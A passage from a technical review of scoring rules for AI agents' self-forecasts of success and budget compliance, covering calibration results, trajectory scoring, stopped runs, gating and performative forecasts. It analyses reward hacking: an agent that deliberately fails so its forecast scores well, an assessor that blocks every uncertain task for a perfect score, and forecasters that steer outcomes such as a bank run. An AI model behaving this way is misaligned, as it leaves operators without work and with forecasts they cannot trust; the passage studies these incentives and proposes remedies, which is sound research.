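The training loss included a calibration term to correct the probabilities, and temperature scaling was applied afterwards. With the calibration term, the ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.04 and the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08. A large fall in the ECE is compatible with a small fall in the Brier score because the Brier score squares the errors, so a gap of 14 percentage points in every bin adds only 0.0196 to it.

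The full system's Brier score of 0.08 has to be judged against a baseline. Forecasting a 12% chance of collision for every example would score about 0.106, and the full system improves on that by roughly a quarter. Three of the alternatives that Zhong and colleagues tested, including a network that takes a single image as input, scored between 0.12 and 0.19, which is worse than the constant forecast.

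Zhong and colleagues' main safety measure is the fraction of collisions that the predictor misses when the alarm threshold is set to catch 90% of them. That fraction should be about 10%, but the reported values range from 14% for the full system to 88% for random predictions. Zhong and colleagues explain that they set the threshold on one part of the data and measured the misses on another. This could explain the 14% but hardly the 88%, because a random predictor that flags 90% of collisions in one sample should flag about 90% in the next. These values therefore can't support a comparison.

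They also tested each configuration of the system in 600 simulated episodes. The full system completed 62% of tasks and had collisions in 3% of episodes, compared with 55% and 4% for the rules without the network's ranking, and 59% and 9% for the ranking without the rules. Removing the calibration term lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with this many episodes, so the better-calibrated probabilities had no clear effect on the robot's success. Again, the logarithmic score appears only in the training loss.

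### When the score is part of an agent's reward

The predictors described so far are separate from the system whose outcome they predict, or at least aren't rewarded for making that outcome predictable. If an agent forecasts its own chance of success and its reward includes a score for that forecast, it can improve the score by forecasting more accurately or by choosing actions whose outcome is easier to forecast.

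Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied this problem in language models that answer a question and then state their confidence. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence. The Brier score is proper, so the model does best to state its true probability of being correct, q. Its expected reward is then

q − q(1 − q) = q².

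This expected reward rises with q, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. Without the reward for correctness, the expected reward would be −q(1 − q), and a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score as well as an answer certain to be correct. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could encourage such deliberately wrong answers.

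Replacing the Brier loss with the logarithmic loss gives an expected reward of q minus the entropy H(q). The slope of this is 1 − ln((1 − q)/q), which is negative until q reaches 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Some values show the difference:

| Chance of success q | Reward with the Brier loss | Reward with the logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
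| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

With the logarithmic loss, a model earns more from a certain failure than from a 60% chance of success. It gains by trying to answer correctly only if its chance of success, q, is above about 65%. The model still does best to state its true confidence, but the proof that the score is proper treats q as fixed, and here the model controls q.

Damani and colleagues derive a general condition. If success earns λ and S is the scoring rule, the reward favours the answer most likely to be correct only when

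S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier score, the left-hand side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ satisfies the condition for every p.

A larger λ still removes most of the practical problem. With λ = 10, certain failure is better than a chance of success only when that chance is below about one in 8,000. If the scorer also limits forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, any λ of at least 6.91 satisfies the condition. The Brier score is therefore convenient but not essential.

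Damani and colleagues trained a language model with about 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They compared their combined reward with a reward for correctness alone. They also trained two separate classifiers to estimate the probability that answers from the model trained for correctness alone were correct, one with the logarithmic loss and one with the Brier loss. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

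| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score, other questions | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a classifier trained on logarithmic loss | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same, with a classifier trained on Brier loss | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Correctness reward plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

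The model in the first row is wrong 37% of the time, and its Brier score and ECE are both 0.37, as one would expect if it claims near-certainty for every answer. On the original kind of question, the combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It improved resolution less, since a constant forecast of 62.1% would have a Brier score of about 0.235, not much worse than the 0.21 with the combined reward. On the other questions, the ECE of 0.21 is still large.

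The two classifiers were trained on different losses, logarithmic and Brier, and neither loss was consistently better. The classifiers were about equally good on the original questions, and the one trained on logarithmic loss did better on the others. But when Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, the two tied on mathematics, and the one trained on Brier loss did better on other subjects, with a Brier score of 0.28 against 0.34.

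Damani and colleagues tested question answering, so what follows about cost budgets is inferred from their formulas. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for keeping its budget, minus the logarithmic loss of its own forecast. If its best available plan has a 60% chance of keeping the budget, it would score higher on average by deliberately breaking the budget and forecasting a violation with certainty. Even in a run that starts well, an agent that has used most of its budget would score higher by making the violation certain once its chance of keeping the budget fell below 65%.

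At high levels of safety, the logarithmic term instead strengthens the incentive to be safe. Raising the chance of keeping the budget from 97% to 99% increases the expected reward by 0.02 if only success is rewarded, by 0.039 if the Brier term is added and by 0.099 if the logarithmic term is added. A designer who wants this stronger incentive could limit which forecasts are allowed and set a large enough reward for keeping the budget.

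An operator can also have a separate model make the forecasts, as with the two classifiers, which removes the agent's incentive to make its own failures predictable. The separate model can't improve its score by changing what happens, as long as nobody acts on its forecasts during the run. Damani and colleagues note that training and running two large models is expensive.

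## Stopped runs and forecasts that affect the outcome

An assessor who watches a run can revise the forecast as costs accumulate. A forecast of 0.97 at the start may fall to 0.60 after a mistake that adds a large cost, then recover if the agent adds little cost afterward. The operator then has a sequence of forecasts p_1, p_2, …, p_T about a single outcome Y and needs one score for the whole sequence.

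### Scoring every step of a run

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the Trajectory Proper Score for language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps and may use tools such as a search engine. The correct forecast at step t is

q_t = P(Y = 1, given everything observed up to step t).

This is the fraction of runs that would succeed if someone restarted the agent many times from that point. Written as a loss, the score is

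w_1 S(p_1, Y) + w_2 S(p_2, Y) + … + w_T S(p_T, Y),

where S is any strictly proper score. The weights are positive numbers that add up to 1, and the evaluator fixes them in advance. By default they fall in a straight line, because an early mistake can affect everything the agent does afterwards. For a run of four steps they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose an assessor says 0.97, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, and the run breaks its budget. The logarithmic losses are 3.51, 2.30, 0.92 and 0.36, and their weighted sum is 2.31. With equal weights it would be 1.77.

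The proof of propriety treats each step separately. Given what the assessor has seen by step t, reporting the honest probability q_t gives the lowest expected loss for that step, and any other report adds a positive excess. The total excess is a weighted sum of these amounts, so it is zero only if every forecast is honest. The proof holds even though all the forecasts concern the same outcome, but the shared outcome matters when comparing assessors, because 1,000 forecasts from one run are not 1,000 independent tests.

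Some evaluators combine an assessor's forecasts into one number and score that number, which can give honest forecasts a worse expected score than exaggerated ones. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, the correct forecast is 0.5 at the first step and either 0.7 or 0.3 at the second. An honest assessor's average is therefore 0.6 or 0.4, although the best final estimate is 0.7 or 0.3. Exaggerating the second forecast to 0.9 or 0.1 brings the average to 0.7 or 0.3 and improves the expected Brier score by 0.01.

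The weights can also distort forecasts if they are calculated from each run's actual length, as in Raghu and colleagues' experiments, because nobody knows that length at the first step. Suppose half of all runs break the budget and end after two steps, and the other half keep it and last four. The first forecast then has a weight of 2/3 in the runs that break the budget and 0.4 in the others, so the best first forecast of the probability of keeping the budget is 0.375 instead of 0.5. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a fixed length, and an operator can avoid it by calculating the weights from the maximum number of steps.

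In the experiments, Google's language model Gemma 4 31B stated its chance of eventual success at every step. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions, HotpotQA contains questions that require several facts, and Tau2-Bench contains simulated customer-support cases. The last three columns give the average logarithmic loss for the model's stated confidence, for the same confidence after Platt scaling, and for a constant forecast of the overall success rate.

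| Benchmark | Completed runs | Success rate | Stated confidence | Recalibrated | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | 84.2% | 0.569 | 0.425 | 0.436 |
| HotpotQA | 1,529 | 58.3% | 2.642 | 0.677 | 0.679 |
| Tau2-Bench | 201 | 44.3% | 6.351 | 0.679 | 0.687 |

On Tau2-Bench, the model's stated chance of success was usually 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibration lowered these figures to 33%, 34% and 47%, and the logarithmic loss fell by almost 5.7 nats. But a common ranking measure, the probability that a successful run received higher confidence than a failed one, stayed at about 0.6, so it would not have revealed the overconfidence.

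The size of the fall depends on how extreme a forecast is allowed to be. Raghu and colleagues limited all forecasts to between 0.000001 and 0.999999, so when a model gave a forecast of 1 and failed, the loss was 13.8 nats. Such failures account for most of the 6.351, and a cap of 0.999 would roughly halve it. After recalibration, the model's confidence was barely more useful than the constant forecast on any of the three benchmarks.

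### Runs that stop before the outcome is known

A run is censored if it stops before anyone knows whether it would have kept its budget. For cost budgets, a violation is known as soon as the cost exceeds the budget, but a run usually has to finish before anyone can say that it kept the budget.

Suppose 10% of 1,000 runs would break their budgets if they ran to the end, at times spread evenly over the run. The correct forecast that a run will keep its budget is then p = 0.90. A power cut stops all the runs halfway, when 50 have broken their budgets and 950 are undecided. If the scorer leaves out the undecided runs, only violations remain, and the best constant forecast is p = 0. If the scorer counts the undecided runs as successes, the violation rate appears to be 5%, and the best constant forecast is p = 0.95.

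Raghu and colleagues' correction gives each undecided run a mixture of the two possible losses. If the run stopped at step Z, and q_Z is the probability that it would have succeeded given everything observed by then, the loss for the forecast at step t is

q_Z S(p_t, 1) + (1 − q_Z) S(p_t, 0).

In the example, 900 of the 950 undecided runs would have kept their budgets, so q_Z is 0.947. An assessor who forecast 0.90 loses 2.303 on each of the 50 violations and 0.221 on each undecided run. The average is 0.325, which equals the expected loss if all the runs had finished.

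The correction assumes that, for any given task, the cut-off time is unrelated to the time at which the outcome would have become known. It also assumes that, given everything that happened before the cut-off, the fact that the run stopped gives no further information about the outcome. A power cut or a fixed step limit can meet both conditions, but a monitor that stops runs because they look dangerous does not, and such monitors are common in safety work. If a monitor stops every run that reaches a cost of 20, the completed runs cannot show how often runs that reach 20 would go on to exceed 25.

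The scorer also has to estimate q_Z, and can do so by restarting the agent several times from where it stopped. Raghu and colleagues did this for 100 HotpotQA runs that had reached the limit of seven steps, with up to ten continuations each. Among the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, the average chance of success was 24%. Two thirds of these runs never succeeded, and almost a quarter succeeded more than half the time. Ten continuations are too few to estimate the risk of a rare violation in any one run, since even ten continuations without a violation are compatible with a 26% risk. But the corrected loss is linear in q_Z, so random errors in the estimates tend to average out over many runs. The scorer can also train a separate model to estimate q_Z, but it must not be the forecaster under evaluation.

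If no estimate is available, Raghu and colleagues suggest setting q_Z to zero, which counts every stopped run as a failure. They prove that the best forecast is then no longer q_t but

m_t = P(the run finishes and succeeds, given everything observed up to step t).

If a random half of the 1,000 budget runs had stopped halfway and the rest had finished, 450 would have finished within budget. The approximation would therefore reward a forecast of 0.45 instead of 0.90. The approximation is more reasonable for question answering, where an agent that has used up its steps has often failed, but even there it changed the results. On the 87 HotpotQA runs, the average loss was 0.469 with the approximation and 0.574 with the estimated probabilities.

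The approximation doesn't reliably overstate the forecaster's loss either. When Raghu and colleagues hid the outcomes of three quarters of the completed runs, the approximation raised the average loss by 0.675 on StrategyQA, where most of the hidden runs had succeeded, but lowered it by 0.056 on HotpotQA. It also lowered the loss on Tau2-Bench, by 0.303 according to the results table or 0.161 according to the accompanying text. The 0.303 matches a figure elsewhere in the paper.

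Some runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop, had stopped naturally. Of 500 runs, 163 finished, 145 reached the limit of 30 steps, and 192 ended because the model wrote commands that the software couldn't read. Raghu and colleagues excluded the 192, since an agent that writes unreadable commands is probably struggling with the task. The average loss of the recalibrated confidence was 0.816 on the finished runs alone and 0.657 when they added the 145 stopped runs and counted them as failures.

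The first of these losses is worse than the 0.693 from always forecasting 0.5, which is strange for recalibrated forecasts. The published numbers would be consistent if the recalibration also counted stopped runs as failures. About 38% of the 308 runs would then be successes, which matches the average forecast, compared with about 72% of the finished runs. A constant forecast of 0.72 would have lost only about 0.59 on the finished runs, and adding the stopped runs as failures would have raised its loss to about 0.92. The treatment of stopped runs therefore matters a great deal in WebShop, but whether counting them as failures raises or lowers the loss depends on how the forecasts were calibrated.

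For budgets, a scorer can do better by estimating q_Z from the cost so far than by taking the opposite shortcut and counting stopped runs as successes. With that shortcut, the best forecast is the probability that nobody sees a violation before the run stops. This is always at least as high as the probability that the budget would be kept, so the shortcut rewards overconfidence about safety.

### When the forecast decides whether the task runs

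Many operators would run a task only if the forecast probability of staying within the budget is at least some threshold, such as 0.95. Blocked tasks have no outcome, so the simplest scoring scheme leaves them out.

This removes the incentive to be honest. If q is 0.97, an assessor who reports 0.97 lets the task run and has an expected loss of 0.135, but could avoid any loss by reporting 0.94, which blocks the task. The assessor's best strategy is to block every task that isn't certain to succeed, which gives a perfect score but leaves the operator with very little work done.

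A fixed penalty for blocked tasks removes most of the problem. Suppose the assessor loses 0.199 for every blocked task, which is the expected loss of an honest forecast exactly at the threshold of 0.95. With q = 0.97, an honest forecast has an expected loss of only 0.135, so the assessor has no reason to understate q and block the task. With q = 0.90, claiming 0.95 to get the task through has an expected loss of 0.346, so the assessor does better to report honestly and let the task be blocked.

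However, the penalty is the same whether the assessor gives a blocked task a 90% or a 10% chance of keeping the constraint, so it doesn't encourage accuracy about blocked tasks. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) call a score quasi-strictly proper if it makes honesty strictly best only for the actions that the decision maker might take. They report that Othman and Sandholm proved that no score can do more than this under a deterministic decision rule. If the forecast determines whether a task runs, some forecasts will never be checked against an outcome.

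Chen and Kash solve this by making the decision partly random. With a gate, the operator runs every task that passes and, say, a random 2% of those that fail. When a task that failed the gate is run, the scorer multiplies its loss by 50. The expected loss for any forecast is then the same as if every task had run, because 0.02 × 50 = 1, so honesty is strictly best for every task. For example, an assessor who believes the probability is 0.97 now expects to lose 0.144 by saying 0.94, but 0.135 by saying 0.97.

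Running blocked tasks can cause the violations the gate is meant to prevent. If the gate blocks 1,000 tasks with an average violation risk of 20%, running 2% of them would cause about four violations, compared with about 200 if there were no gate. Whether four is acceptable depends on how harmful the violations are and how much the operator gains from learning whether blocking the tasks was justified.

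Running a smaller percentage of the blocked tasks causes fewer violations but makes the scores noisier. Suppose an assessor correctly gives each blocked task an 80% chance of keeping its budget. If 2% of these tasks run, the operator needs about 90 times as many blocked tasks to measure the average loss as precisely as if all of them had run. The percentage can also depend on the forecast, as long as it is never zero and the scorer divides each score by the chance that the task had of running. An operator could run 5% of the tasks with forecasts just below the threshold and 0.1% of those with a stated risk of violation above one half. If even one violation would be intolerable, the random runs would have to take place in a simulator, and the assessor would then be forecasting what happens in the simulator.

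Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider a client who won't randomise and always follows an expert's recommendation. They show that an ordinary Brier score would lead the expert to recommend whatever is easiest to predict, even if it is certain to fail. They propose giving or selling the expert shares in the result instead. For a gate at 0.95, a share could pay 1 dollar if the task runs and stays within its budget, cost the holder 19 dollars if the task runs and exceeds its budget, and pay nothing if the task doesn't run. If q is the probability that the task would stay within its budget, a share in a task that runs has an expected value of 20q − 19 dollars. This is positive only if q is above 0.95, so the assessor and the operator want the same tasks to run. If the operator offers more shares at rising prices, the assessor will buy until the price reaches the expected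 value, so the price at which the assessor stops reveals that value.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that this expected value is the only thing that can be strictly elicited without distorting the recommendation. This is a minor limitation here, because with two outcomes the expected value determines q. It would matter more if the operator also wanted separate probabilities for small and large overruns.

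Another option is to have forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that if two or more forecasters receive scores that add up to zero, the client chooses the best action in every equilibrium, without randomising. Making an outcome easier to predict then helps a forecaster's rivals as much as it helps the forecaster.

### A gate for token budgets

Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, describes a working gate of this kind. The software controls what AI agents spend on language-model tokens and estimates their carbon emissions. Before each action, it predicts the cost and allows the action only if

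P(cost of the action ≤ remaining budget) ≥ 1 − δ.

The program adds a safety margin to the predicted token use, based on a normal distribution. For δ = 5%, the margin is 1.645 standard deviations. If an action is predicted to use 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, the gate allows it only when at least about 4,820 tokens remain.

Real costs don't follow a normal distribution. In Besanson's test on real data, costs stayed within a limit meant to hold 95% of the time only 92% of the time. A margin set by conformal prediction reached 95.2%, but the released software doesn't include it yet.

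These percentages cover all proposed actions, but the operator cares about the admitted ones. If the gate admits half of the actions and all the bad predictions are in that half, the failure rate among admitted actions is twice as high. The guarantee also applies only to single actions, so over 20 admitted actions with δ = 5% it allows one expected breach, which is weak protection for a whole run's budget. Besanson gives a separate bound on total overspend, based on Ville's inequality, but leaves a gate that rejects whole plans to future work.

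Even so, a gate can keep spending within a budget much more reliably than a penalty on average cost. Besanson compared his gate with a penalty tuned so that expected spending met the budget. Spending exceeded the budget in 91.5% of the simulations with the penalty and in none with the gate.

The cost predictor learns from the logged costs of actions that ran. It is an ordinary regression, so training doesn't reward it for blocking actions to improve a score, but its data still leave out the blocked actions. When it underestimates the cost of some kind of action, the gate lets the action through and the logged cost corrects the error. But an overestimate large enough to block the action every time is never corrected, because the log never contains the evidence against it. Running a few blocked actions at random would fix this too, and would do little harm if the action only wastes some tokens.

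### When people react to the forecast

McCarthy explicitly assumed in his 1956 paper on scoring rules that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. A gate breaks this assumption by stopping the run. A forecast can also change the outcome of a run that goes ahead, if people read it and behave differently. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

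*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes the reaction to a published forecast with a function f. If the assessor publishes p, the budget holds with probability f(p). An honest forecast is one that is still correct after publication, so f(p) = p, and more than one value of p may satisfy this.

Suppose a few teams share a budget. If the assessor says the budget will probably hold, everyone spends normally, and it holds with probability 0.90. If the assessor says it will probably break, the teams rush to spend their share before the money runs out, and it holds with probability 0.02. Forecasts of 0.90 and 0.02 are therefore both honest. Their expected logarithmic losses are 0.325 and 0.098, so an assessor who cares only about the score will forecast 0.02. The Brier score gives the same incentive, with expected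 losses of 0.090 and 0.020. In general, an honest forecaster's expected loss is a concave function of the probability, so when there are several honest forecasts, either the highest or the lowest has the best expected score, whether or not it leads to a good outcome.

The forecast with the best expected score is often not honest. Suppose people react gradually, so that each rise of 10 percentage points in the forecast raises the true probability by 2 points, and suppose the only honest forecast is 0.80. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is 0.90, which raises the true probability to 0.82. This forecast is 8 points too high, but it makes the outcome more predictable, so the expected loss falls from 0.160 to 0.154. Under the logarithmic score, the best forecast is about 0.855, with a true probability of 0.811.

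If warnings make operators more careful, the effect is reversed. Suppose each rise of 10 points in the forecast lowers the true probability by 2 points, and the honest forecast is again 0.80. The assessor then gets the best expected Brier score by forecasting about 0.76, which makes the operator more careful and raises the true probability to 0.81. This dishonesty is less worrying, though an operator who took the 0.76 literally would waste some effort.

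Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with a larger reaction, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run and depositors read the forecast. Three forecasts are honest: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the logarithmic score, 10% and 90% have the same expected loss of 0.325, although the 90% forecast probably ruins the bank. Under their formula for the depositors' reaction, a forecast of about 97% raises the true chance of a run to 94% and has a lower expected loss than either, 0.252.

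They prove that no strictly proper score avoids this problem for every possible reaction, and that under fairly mild conditions an honest forecast between 0 and 1 is almost never optimal. With two outcomes, a specially designed score can make the dishonesty as small as the scorer likes if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. But the penalties become very uneven. If the true probability can move as much as the forecast does, and the scorer wants forecasts to be within 0.7 percentage points of the truth, a small error near two thirds is penalized about 130,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. They also prove that every score with such a guarantee has similarly uneven penalties, and that with three outcomes the guarantee is impossible.

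A more practical remedy is to train the forecaster by repeated risk minimisation. The designer publishes a forecast, records what happens, fits the next forecast to those outcomes as if the forecast had no effect on them, and repeats. If this process converges, it converges on an honest forecast. In the bank example, it ends at 10% if the first forecast is 50%, and at 90% if the first forecast is 70%. The first forecast still determines how likely the bank is to fail, but the forecaster isn't steering towards whichever outcome is easier to predict.

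An operator can also seal some forecasts, say a random tenth, until the run is over and score only those, so that the assessor can't gain by influencing anyone. The assessor will then forecast what happens when nobody reads the forecast. That may be more useful to an operator deciding whether to intervene, but it won't match the violation rate in runs where people saw the warning and acted on it.
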